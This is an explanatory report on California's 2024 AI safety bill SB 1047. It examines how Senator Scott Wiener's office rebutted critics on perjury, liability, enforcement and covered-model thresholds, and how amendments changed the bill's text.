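# How Senator Scott Wiener's Office Answered Claims About California's SB 1047 in 2024

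## What did Wiener's office publish about SB 1047, and what was it answering?

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether their models could cause catastrophic harm and to guard against it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups formally backed it as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

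While the bill was pending, Wiener and his staff published letters and press releases answering claims about it, many of which they called false or inaccurate. Legislators kept amending the bill, so an answer that matched its text on one date might not match it a month earlier or later.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any "covered model", which initially meant one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could also produce a covered model if it was expensive enough. Unmodified copies and lesser modifications counted as "derivatives". Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, contrasted the bill's approach with a Colorado bill that regulated AI by business sector or application.

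The harms at issue were "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

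Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against unauthorized access and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and adopt a written safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy or derivative the developer still controlled. Opponents called this a "kill switch". The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to submit yearly statements of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo yearly outside audits.

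The bill gave enforcement to the state Attorney General, who could sue for penalties, damages or a court order. It also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

Much of this differed in earlier versions. An early text centered on a "positive safety determination", in which a developer would decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. By April the California Legislature (2024) had renamed this a "limited duty exemption", and in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping it. The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to receive developers'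 filings, but the August 15 amendments removed it. Wiener accepted those amendments when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

### The office's letters and releases

The office began with a February press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. There was no opposition campaign to answer yet, but the release already contained positions that Wiener would defend that summer. In it, the office said that the bill created "no new obligations for startups" and that its duties fell on a handful of extremely large developers. The office also included endorsements from AI researchers, startup founders and retired national security officials.

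The bill then drew little notice for some weeks. A series of strong objections later spread across Twitter and Substack, as Mowshowitz described in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Wiener replied on May 20 with *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), a signed essay not aimed at any single opponent. Near the top, he said that the bill did not ban training or releasing any model, require a license, threaten prison for training or releasing a model, allow private lawsuits, or ban potentially hazardous capabilities, and that nobody was "fast tracking" it.

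The open letter was more conciliatory than that list suggests. Wiener distinguished "thoughtful, good faith concerns" from inaccurate and inflammatory posts. He acknowledged the worry that the current wording could burden smaller developers and academics, said he was considering changes to the definitions of "covered model" and "derivative," and promised a town hall.

Wiener took a harder tone on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to the leaders of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that a16z had published its own open letter against the bill a week earlier. Wiener complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, and he arranged his reply under four numbered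 headings. Three begin with the words "False claim": that developers would go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, that the bill created new liability for startups, and that it would drive companies out of California. Under the fourth, "Inaccurate claims about specific provisions in the bill", he addressed complaints about ordinary software, vague wording, an arbitrary threshold and a de facto ban on open-source AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

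Some of Wiener's answers were milder than those labels. He responded to the complaint about vagueness by saying that language can always be improved and inviting alternative wording. He wrote that he could "understand this concern" about the threshold. Both are ordinary policy disagreements, and labeling them inaccuracies made the opponents' letters look more error-ridden than his replies showed.

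Wiener gave a firmer answer on relocation. Y Combinator had argued that companies would have a massive incentive to leave California because those outside the state would escape the burden. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The final text's definition of "developer" supports his main point because it has no headquarters test, although it also lacks the phrase "doing business in California." Foley & Lardner read the July version as applying to companies that train or provide covered models in California. On either reading, moving the head office to Texas would not have been enough to avoid the bill. The claim that the bill would make California less attractive to founders was a prediction, and Wiener could answer it only by pointing to earlier warnings, such as those about the state's data privacy law, that he said had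 not come true.

On August 7, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener, a fellow Democrat, asking that the Legislature put the bill aside for further study. She argued that the science of AI testing was too immature to legislate on, that the bill put hypothetical dangers ahead of present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that it would discourage open-source releases. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower provisions. Wiener replied on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), under seven headings, and told her that some of her claims were "factually inaccurate".

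Wiener had a fair reply to the charge that California was ignoring present harms from AI. He listed nine other AI bills then before the Legislature, several of them about deepfakes, and explained that Sacramento usually takes up such problems one bill at a time. His reply about companies withholding products was less complete. Lofgren had cited Meta's decision not to release advanced models in Europe, but Wiener wrote about firms relocating and didn't address her example, even though a company can stay in California and still decline to release a model there.

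Several shorter statements followed in August, including a release listing the August 15 amendments. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill in her *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* of August 16, and TechCrunch reported that Wiener replied that he "respectfully and strongly" disagreed. OpenAI (2024) sent him a letter of opposition on August 21, and the office answered the same day with *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Wiener's main point was that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision and had instead argued for leaving the matter to Congress. The office attached statements of support from two former defense officials. The statement from retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had already appeared in the February launch release, nine amended versions of the bill earlier.

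The office's last releases before the veto, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, announced votes and did not rebut any particular critic. There is no known document from the office titled "myths and facts", and the July 1 letter is the nearest equivalent. Outside groups published explainers, including the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a set of nine short answers dated August 20.

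### What the co-sponsors wrote

The bill's campaign website carried both Wiener's letters and papers by the co-sponsors, so it is easy to mistake the co-sponsors' words for the senator's. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which summarized the amendments before the amended text was published. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to Pelosi, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats. The site also had an unsigned page of highlights and questions, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which linked to a walk-through of the bill.

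These papers were sometimes less careful or less current than the office's own. Lofgren had objected that the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. Wiener conceded that NIST had issued no final guidance but pointed to a detailed draft. When the House Democrats made the same objection, Gandhi called it "just outright false" and wrote that NIST had released guidance in July, without mentioning that it was a draft. The unsigned page defines a covered model in its highlights by both computing power and cost, but an answer further down still includes "other models with similar capabilities", a test from the bill's spring versions.

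### Which text each document described

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) reproduces the official bill history, which lists the bill as introduced, ten amended versions and the enrolled bill that went to the governor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the same dates for these versions. The table pairs each document with the version of the bill in print at the time.

| Date in 2024 | Document | Version in print | Next amendment |
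|---|---|---|---|
| February | Senator Scott Wiener's office, launch release | February 7 (introduced) | March 20 |
| May 20 | Wiener, open letter to the AI community | May 16 | June 5 |
| July 1 | Wiener, letter to Y Combinator and a16z | June 20 | July 3 |
| August 11 | Wiener, letter to Lofgren | July 3 | August 19 |
| About August 15 | Calvin, overview of amendments (co-sponsor) | July 3 | August 19 |
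| August 21 | Office's release answering OpenAI | August 19 | August 22 |
| Week after August 16 | Gandhi, reply to House Democrats (co-sponsor) | August 19 or 22 | August 22 or none |
| August 28 | Senator Scott Wiener's office, release on Assembly passage | August 22 | None |
| About August 29 | Senator Scott Wiener's office, release on final passage | August 22 | None |
| Undated | *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* (campaign site) | Mixes spring and later text | Unclear |

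All three of Wiener's letters came out shortly before a vote. The Senate voted the day after the open letter, the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted the day after the letter to the investors, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee acted four days after the letter to Lofgren.

According to the official tallies, the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 on August 29. The office's releases instead gave 49–15 for the Assembly and 29–9 for the final Senate vote. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 in the Assembly, and KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* gave 41–16 in the article and 41–9 in a photo caption. Some of these differences probably arose because members added or changed votes after the roll call.

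### The dispute over pace

In May, Wiener wrote that the bill was going through "the usual deliberative legislative process", with more than three months left for amendments. He did not mention the Senate floor vote due the next day. By mid-July, Goldman was describing the bill as having "moved swiftly" toward becoming law. Lofgren began her August letter by saying that she had not expected the bill to move quickly and felt obliged to comment now that it had.

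Wiener called this "somewhat puzzling". He had published a detailed outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill in February, and since then it had passed four policy committees, one fiscal committee and one floor vote. That count matches the official history. The outline was an intent bill, SB 294, according to the history of the act on Kris Yotam's wiki. Legislators use an intent bill to announce what they plan to do, and leave the binding rules for later.

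Lofgren and Wiener were partly addressing different points. Wiener's list of committees shows only that the bill skipped no step, which Lofgren had not alleged. The bill went from introduction to final passage in under seven months, and its wording was still changing near the end. The August 15 package reached print on August 19, nine days before the Assembly voted, and one more set of amendments followed on August 22. Anyone who had studied the bill in the spring had a lot to reread in little time.

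## Could developers go to jail, and did the bill create new liability?

Wiener replied most sharply to a claim by Y Combinator. In June 2024 the incubator and roughly 140 AI startups signed a letter opposing SB 1047. The letter was Y Combinator's first public position on the bill, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The signatories argued that people who misuse AI should answer for the misuse, and they objected to a penalty of perjury in the bill. They wrote that because of this penalty, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

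Wiener had already answered a version of this claim in his May 20 open letter. He said that the bill's only criminal penalties were for perjury, which he described as intentionally lying to the government, and that nobody is convicted of perjury for an honest mistake. On July 1, he called Y Combinator's sentence "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". He wrote that perjury did not cover good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model, or wrong predictions about how a model would perform.

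### What an officer had to swear to

As introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer that judged its model safe before training to certify the basis for that judgment under penalty of perjury. By the summer, the main sworn document was a yearly "certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign it, and it went to the Frontier Model Division. The quoted words appear in the June 5 and July 3 texts, the versions just before and after the one in print when Wiener wrote to the investors.

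Under the July 3 text, the certification had to include:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable";
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would still fail to prevent those harms;
- an account of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests performed.

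A developer also had to file a sworn certification within 30 days of first releasing a model.

None of this made it a crime to overlook a way someone might misuse a model. An officer who honestly reported a low risk and turned out to be wrong would not have committed perjury. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which the Brookings Institution published two days before the veto, agreed. It noted that a California perjury conviction requires the defendant to have known the statement was false, and listed Y Combinator's claim among the misrepresentations of the bill. It also said that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove.

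Still, the bill did create some criminal exposure. According to the official digest printed with the July 3 text, it expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury". *Block SB 1047*, an article opposing the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the expansion could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration. Wiener had called a16z's claim that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" "misleading". But the claim accurately described the text, and Wiener acknowledged in the same paragraph that people who intentionally lied to the government could be criminally liable. He also complained that a16z had implied that startups were covered. Whether they were depends on the bill's thresholds.

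### The argument that moved from jail to deterrence

In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated August 2, Andreessen Horowitz largely gave up the idea that a developer could go to jail for a failure of foresight. The firm told him he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". It added that the precise legal term in California was willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act together with knowledge of the facts.

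The firm then objected to the content of officers' sworn certifications. Nobody can measure the chance that a safety protocol will fail, so an officer would have to decide which dangers to mention and how to describe them. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that fear of prosecution would discourage development, and that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative. It cited research in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume of financial disclosures passed a certain level. The firm wrote that large companies could absorb the legal costs, but startups would have to pay outside counsel.

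*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, also questioned how a developer could declare under penalty of perjury that it had complied, when the bill required protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks" and leading researchers disagreed about what those would be. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* went further and claimed that anyone training a large, expensive model in California would incur criminal liability by signing such a forward-looking statement. That claim was wrong because signing an honest statement was not a crime.

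The deterrence argument is more plausible than the original jail claim. A careful officer may hesitate to swear to a vague legal conclusion even if a conviction is very unlikely. But vagueness makes a lie harder to prove, and Wiener could fairly reply that officers who reported their real assessment had little to fear.

Andreessen Horowitz also overstated two details. It warned that officers might face charges for leaving out a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", but the clause covered only harms that a model may *reasonably* cause. And it complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products went on sale. That was true of the spring versions, which required a developer claiming an exemption to file a sworn certification before training, but under the July 3 text the certifications were due after release.

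### Removing the penalty

The August 15 amendments removed the penalty of perjury, thirteen days after Andreessen Horowitz urged Wiener to reconsider it. In its release on the amendments, the office said that opponents had "misrepresented this provision" and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. In May, Wiener had defended criminal penalties as "appropriate here because of the extreme seriousness of the public safety risks". He had therefore changed his mind about whether the bill needed the clause, though he hadn't necessarily accepted Y Combinator's reading of it.

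Brian Chau, a critic of the bill, took the removal as an admission. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he wrote that the bill no longer involved "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", something Wiener had "initially denied the bill was doing". Wiener's denial was correct, because under the earlier texts the offense was making false sworn statements, not publishing a model. A legislator may also drop a clause because it loses the bill too much support, even if he disagrees with the criticism.

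Under the final text, a chief technology officer or more senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance with much the same content, but the statement was unsworn and went to the Attorney General. The drafters also softened one item by requiring "an assessment of" the nature and magnitude of possible harms, where the July version had required the nature and magnitude themselves.

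A company that lied in this statement could still have been in legal trouble. Calvin, writing for the co-sponsor, said that the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", and Brookings described the replacement as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Neither named a statute. The final text penalizes auditors who knowingly misrepresent material facts in a report, but has no separate penalty for a developer that files a false statement of compliance. The office's claim that civil penalties replaced criminal ones therefore depended mostly on other laws, which the bill expressly left in force. Calvin's claim that the bill imposed "no new criminal liability" fits the final text, though some false filings might still have been crimes under existing laws.

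Brookings doubted that the change would matter much in practice, because people are rarely convicted of perjury. But after August, opponents could no longer point to a crime in the bill.

### Existing lawsuits and new ones

The second "false claim" Wiener rebutted was that the bill created new liability for startups. He replied that people could already sue developers under tort law, which lets them recover money for harm that others wrongfully cause. He wrote in May that if a model of any size caused harm of any scale, the victim could go to court and try to prove the case, although he acknowledged that this area of law was "new and unsettled". SB 1047 covered only the largest models and left enforcement to the Attorney General. In July he called its liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law".

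Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing law was less threatening than Wiener suggested. Most software users have a contract with the developer, and the firm quoted a 2022 California decision under which such a contract can bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. The decision helps a developer whose business customer has lost revenue, but it is much less relevant to the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since people killed by a biological weapon or hurt in an attack on a power grid would mostly have no contract with the developer.

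The firm's account of what the bill added was better supported. Developers would have to meet the bill's security, testing and audit requirements without agreed benchmarks for AI safety. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as well as court orders to shut down or delete a model. A tort suit is normally brought by someone who has been harmed, but under SB 1047 a missing protocol would have been a violation even if the model had never hurt anyone.

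SB 1047 would almost certainly have added to developers' existing liability. The June 5, July 3 and final texts all made the bill's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and preserved existing rights and remedies. Injured people would have kept every claim they already had, and the Attorney General would have gained another. Wiener was right that the new liability was narrower than tort law, but a developer covered by the bill would have faced both. In his letter, he labeled the claim of new liability false, yet referred to "the liability created by SB 1047" in the same section. The claim was false only for companies outside the bill's scope.

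Two days after that letter, the July 3 amendments added another difference between the bill and ordinary negligence law. They voided any contract term by which a developer tried to waive its liability under the bill or shift it to customers. Developers therefore could not have relied on such terms in suits under the bill, as they might in ordinary negligence suits.

### When could the Attorney General sue?

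On July 1, Wiener incorrectly wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a covered developer failed to perform a safety evaluation or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

The July 3 version shows the section in print that day as struck-out text. That section allowed the Attorney General to sue on finding that "a person is violating this chapter", with no mention of a catastrophe. A court could impose the 10% and 30% penalties even if no harm had occurred. It could issue an injunction or order a model deleted only after death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or in response to an imminent risk to public safety, but even those conditions fell far short of a catastrophe. The chapter also covered more than safety testing, so the operator of a large computing cluster could have violated it by failing to collect customers' identifying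 information. The real limits were temporary. Courts could not impose the penalties for violations before 2026, or award damages to injured people for violations before July 2025.

Wiener had described these powers more accurately in the May letter. He tied damages to catastrophic harm, but he listed civil penalties separately and said that the Attorney General could block a model that posed an imminent threat, so readers could tell that the state could act before a disaster. But he played down the penalties, calling them "extremely modest except in the case of repeated, flagrant, malicious behavior". The May 16 text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and the June 5 amendments changed the base to computing cost. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30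 million for any later one, whether or not it was flagrant.

The main changes came in August, as the table shows.

| | In print on July 1 | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's suit | Any violation | Any violation | Any violation |
| Penalty of 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | No harm needed | No harm needed | Only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk |
| Injunction | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent risk | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent risk | No such condition in the bill |
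| Money damages | Available | Available | Available |

Calvin said developers could "now" face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, which confirms that the earlier text had allowed penalties without either. Brookings called this the bill's most significant amendment, said the AI developer Anthropic had requested it, and judged that it "significantly decreases the protective power of SB-1047".

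Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, likewise wrote that the state could seek an injunction only after an event. The final text applied the new condition to the large penalties but not to injunctions, which it listed separately. Calvin explained that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written after the amendments, likewise separated fines, which required harm or imminent risk, from injunctions, which courts could also order. An Attorney General who met the ordinary test for an injunction would not have had to wait for a disaster. The penalties did not require a disaster either, since "harm to property" had no minimum amount. Wiener's "if and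 only if" would therefore have been wrong even after the August amendments.

Wiener was nearly right that private citizens could not sue under the bill. The exception was that the July 3 and final texts let employees who suffered retaliation for whistleblowing ask a court for an injunction.

Andreessen Horowitz simplified in the other direction. In its August letter, it said the bill let the Attorney General "impose" penalties, and warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General ordered it shut down. A court would have made both decisions, and under the July 3 text it could order a shutdown only if the model had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent risk.

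### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The August amendments also changed the standard for judging a developer's precautions from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The spring versions had set a demanding test for exemptions, requiring a developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June 5 amendments replaced that test with "reasonable assurance", a phrase the bill already used for safety protocols, and specified that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

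Reasonable assurance concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, while reasonable care concerns whether the developer took the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A developer could take reasonable care and still release a model that later caused harm. The final text listed four considerations for judging care, none of them conclusive: the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Versions before July 3 had included similar factors for use in model jury instructions.

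Some opponents had claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that their models were safe. Brookings rejected that reading, citing the sentence that ruled out full certainty, but thought reasonable assurance had probably demanded more than reasonable care. It expected the amendment to make safety efforts less rigorous but increase legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. Dean Ball, another critic of the bill, was not convinced that the amendment provided legal certainty. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he still called the compliance standards "murky". Developers had few court decisions to show them what reasonable care means for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

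The change strengthened Wiener's tort argument. In May and July he had compared the bill with the common-law duty of reasonable care, although the bill then required reasonable assurance. From August the two standards matched, and Brookings could plausibly write that the bill "largely clarifies" what the existing duty meant for the most advanced models. The yearly audits, published protocols and statements to the Attorney General were still new obligations.

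## Which companies and models did the bill cover?

Wiener's answers on jail and liability also relied on the claim that SB 1047 did not apply to startups at all. The truth of that claim depended on the bill's definition of a covered model, which legislators rewrote several times between June and August 2024.

### From capability to cost

The spring versions of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks, according to an April analysis for the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither test included a dollar threshold.

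The performance test would have covered smaller developers each year. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, but the bill fixed the standard at what 10^26 FLOP could achieve "in 2024". A company that matched that standard in 2028 with a much smaller training run would still have had a covered model. The April analysis recorded that Wiener had agreed to delete "in 2024", but the words were still in the bill when the June 5 amendments removed the whole test.

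Under that text, the office's February promise of "no new obligations for startups" depended on a forecast of who could afford to build such models. The $100 million in Wiener's May 20 open letter was an estimate of what a training run that size would cost. It was not yet a legal threshold, so a startup that completed such a run for less would not have been exempt.

Wiener then turned the estimate into a rule, announcing the change at a town hall where he said he wanted the bill to be "light touch", Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Under the June 5 text from the California Legislature, a model had to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs at average cloud prices to be covered. The dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026.

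After June 5, the bill did not cover cheap but capable models. However, the campaign site's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* kept the old performance test beside the new rule, so a founder with such a model could have concluded either that the bill covered it or that it did not.

| Text | Model trained from scratch | Fine-tuned version of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Spring versions | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | A derivative, however extensive the fine-tuning |
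| June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning took over 25% of the original computing |
| June 20 and July 3 | Same as June 5 | Covered at 3×10^25 FLOP, whatever the cost |
| August 19 and final | Same as June 5 | Covered at 3×10^25 FLOP if the cost exceeded $10 million |

### The fine-tuning exception

On July 1, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". But the June 20 amendments, then in print, had added a way for a model to be covered regardless of its cost, shown in the third row of the table. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

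Wiener mentioned this once in the same letter, in a passage on earlier amendments, where he wrote that developers might also face obligations if they used "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning. He left it out everywhere else. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set out the new fine-tuning rule in full in its analysis, but it also left the rule out of the synopsis at the front, where it wrote that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million". The law firm Orrick (2024) gave the fine-tuning threshold in its July summary without mentioning a cost.

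Wiener used the $100 million figure to conclude that the bill reached "only large labs, not startups", but a company could create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one while spending far less than that. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out on August 2, and its reading of the bill's text was correct. Wiener's statement can be defended if it is read strictly as a claim about models, because every fine-tuned covered model starts from another covered model on which somebody had already spent more than $100 million.

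Without a cost floor for fine-tuning, the bill could have placed more duties on a smaller project than on a larger one. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so that fine-tuning with 3×10^25 FLOP costs $30 million. If computing prices then fall fivefold, the same fine-tuning costs $6 million. Under the July 3 text, a startup that spent $6 million fine-tuning a covered model would have taken on the full set of duties. A startup that spent $20 million training its own model from scratch, with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, would have had none, because its model cost less than $100 million.

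No covered model existed in 2024, so nobody could fine-tune one yet. The threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP was also so much fine-tuning that few startups would have come near it soon. The committee's analysis cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model processes. Using OpenAI's guidance, the analysis estimated that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens.

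Wiener was more careful in his next letter, to Lofgren on August 11. In his main statement of the bill's scope, he wrote that it covered models costing over $100 million "(or derivative models that have been overhauled at significant expense)". The text in print that day still set only a computing threshold for derivative models, with no minimum expense. The August 15 amendments added the $10 million minimum. Under them, the startup in the example above that spent $6 million would no longer have been covered, but one that spent $30 million at the original prices still would have been.

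Calvin explained that a developer also had to do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself. If a company built on an open model, the computing that others had already put into that model would not count toward the threshold.

The new floor appears to have introduced a drafting mistake. The California Legislature's final text also included the requirement to exceed $10 million in the definition of a derivative. Read literally, that clause counted a copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 FLOP as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Cheaply fine-tuned copies, by far the most common kind, would have been neither covered models nor derivatives under it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since they wanted original developers to plan for later modifications. The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative simply as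 a copy or modified version of a covered model.

So even after August, the bill could cover a developer whose costs were below $100 million. But in its reaction to the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the office said that the bill would cover only systems "costing over $100 million to train".

### Were startups close to the threshold?

The bill had no exemption for startups and no test for a company's age, staff or revenue, so a startup that trained a $100 million model would have had the same duties as Google. The campaign site's claim that the "vast majority" of startups were not covered was therefore easier to defend than Wiener's unqualified statement that startups were not covered.

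Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, because many of them, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the bill's cost test counted only the computing used to train a particular model, and money raised from investors also pays for salaries, data, failed experiments and running the product for customers. The firm did cite reporting that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing, which partly supports its claim, though a company can spread that computing over several models. To be covered, a model also had to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

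By that measure, no startup or other developer had a covered model in mid-2024. The Assembly committee put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz's figures were higher but still below it. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, the firm counted at least three models above 3×10^25 FLOP: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. It presented them as already exceeding the bill's threshold.

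This was a mistake, because the 3×10^25 figure applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm compared it with the computing companies had used to train their models originally, for which the threshold was more than three times higher. The correct count under either test was zero. The firm also noted that the number of models above 10^23 FLOP had grown from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, but that level is a thousandth of the bill's threshold, so the growth is little help in determining who would have been covered.

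The firm made a better argument about growth, citing an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 3×10^25 FLOP would reach the 10^26 threshold in about ten months, and one using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about twenty. The campaign's claim that the bill applied only to models "larger than any in existence today" was accurate in 2024 but would probably not have stayed so for long.

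Cheaper computing would not necessarily have brought startups under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz invoked Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computer chips, and compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to a smartphone. Those controls limited computing speed alone, but SB 1047 also had a cost test, so a new model would have needed more computing to be covered as prices fell. If prices fell fivefold, $100 million would buy 5×10^26 FLOP, and a model trained from scratch would have to exceed that amount. The comparison did fit the fine-tuning rule, which had no cost test until August.

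The firm also warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a derivative had no minimum size. This confused the models the bill was concerned with and the people it regulated. Its safety duties fell on developers, defined as those who trained a covered model from scratch or did enough fine-tuning to create a new one. A startup that added a few tools to somebody else's model did neither. But many startups rely on models released by larger companies, so the bill could have hurt them indirectly if it discouraged those releases.

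### Who could move the thresholds?

Y Combinator called the 10^26 FLOP figure arbitrary and doubted that it would reflect the risks of future models. Wiener defended it as a way to exempt models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number. The Assembly committee was less sure of the figure. It thought GPT-4 could "possibly" but probably not cause a critical harm, pointed out that the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, and acknowledged that models at 10^26 FLOP might be harmless.

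The committee responded with June amendments that let the Frontier Model Division reset both computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. It described this power as "considerably constrained". Andreessen Horowitz later complained that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on the power, and predicted that the Division would use it to cover more and more startups.

The committee was right about models trained from scratch. The Division had to follow technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models posing the greatest risk. More importantly, it could not change the $100 million minimum for training costs. A startup that spent $20 million training a model would have stayed outside the bill even if the Division had lowered the computing threshold.

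Startups that fine-tuned covered models had no such protection before August. The Division could have cut the fine-tuning threshold to a small fraction of 3×10^25 FLOP, and the standards it had to follow were broad enough to justify quite different numbers. The firm had identified a real weakness here, which the August amendments fixed with a $10 million floor that no agency could change. The amendments also made the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, responsible for updating the thresholds, and required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve any new regulations. They loosened one phrase, requiring the updated definition to apply to models posing "significant" risk instead of "the greatest risk", as in the June version.

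The committee recognized a drawback to fixed dollar amounts. If the price of 10^26 FLOP fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the Legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover them, because no regulator could have done so.

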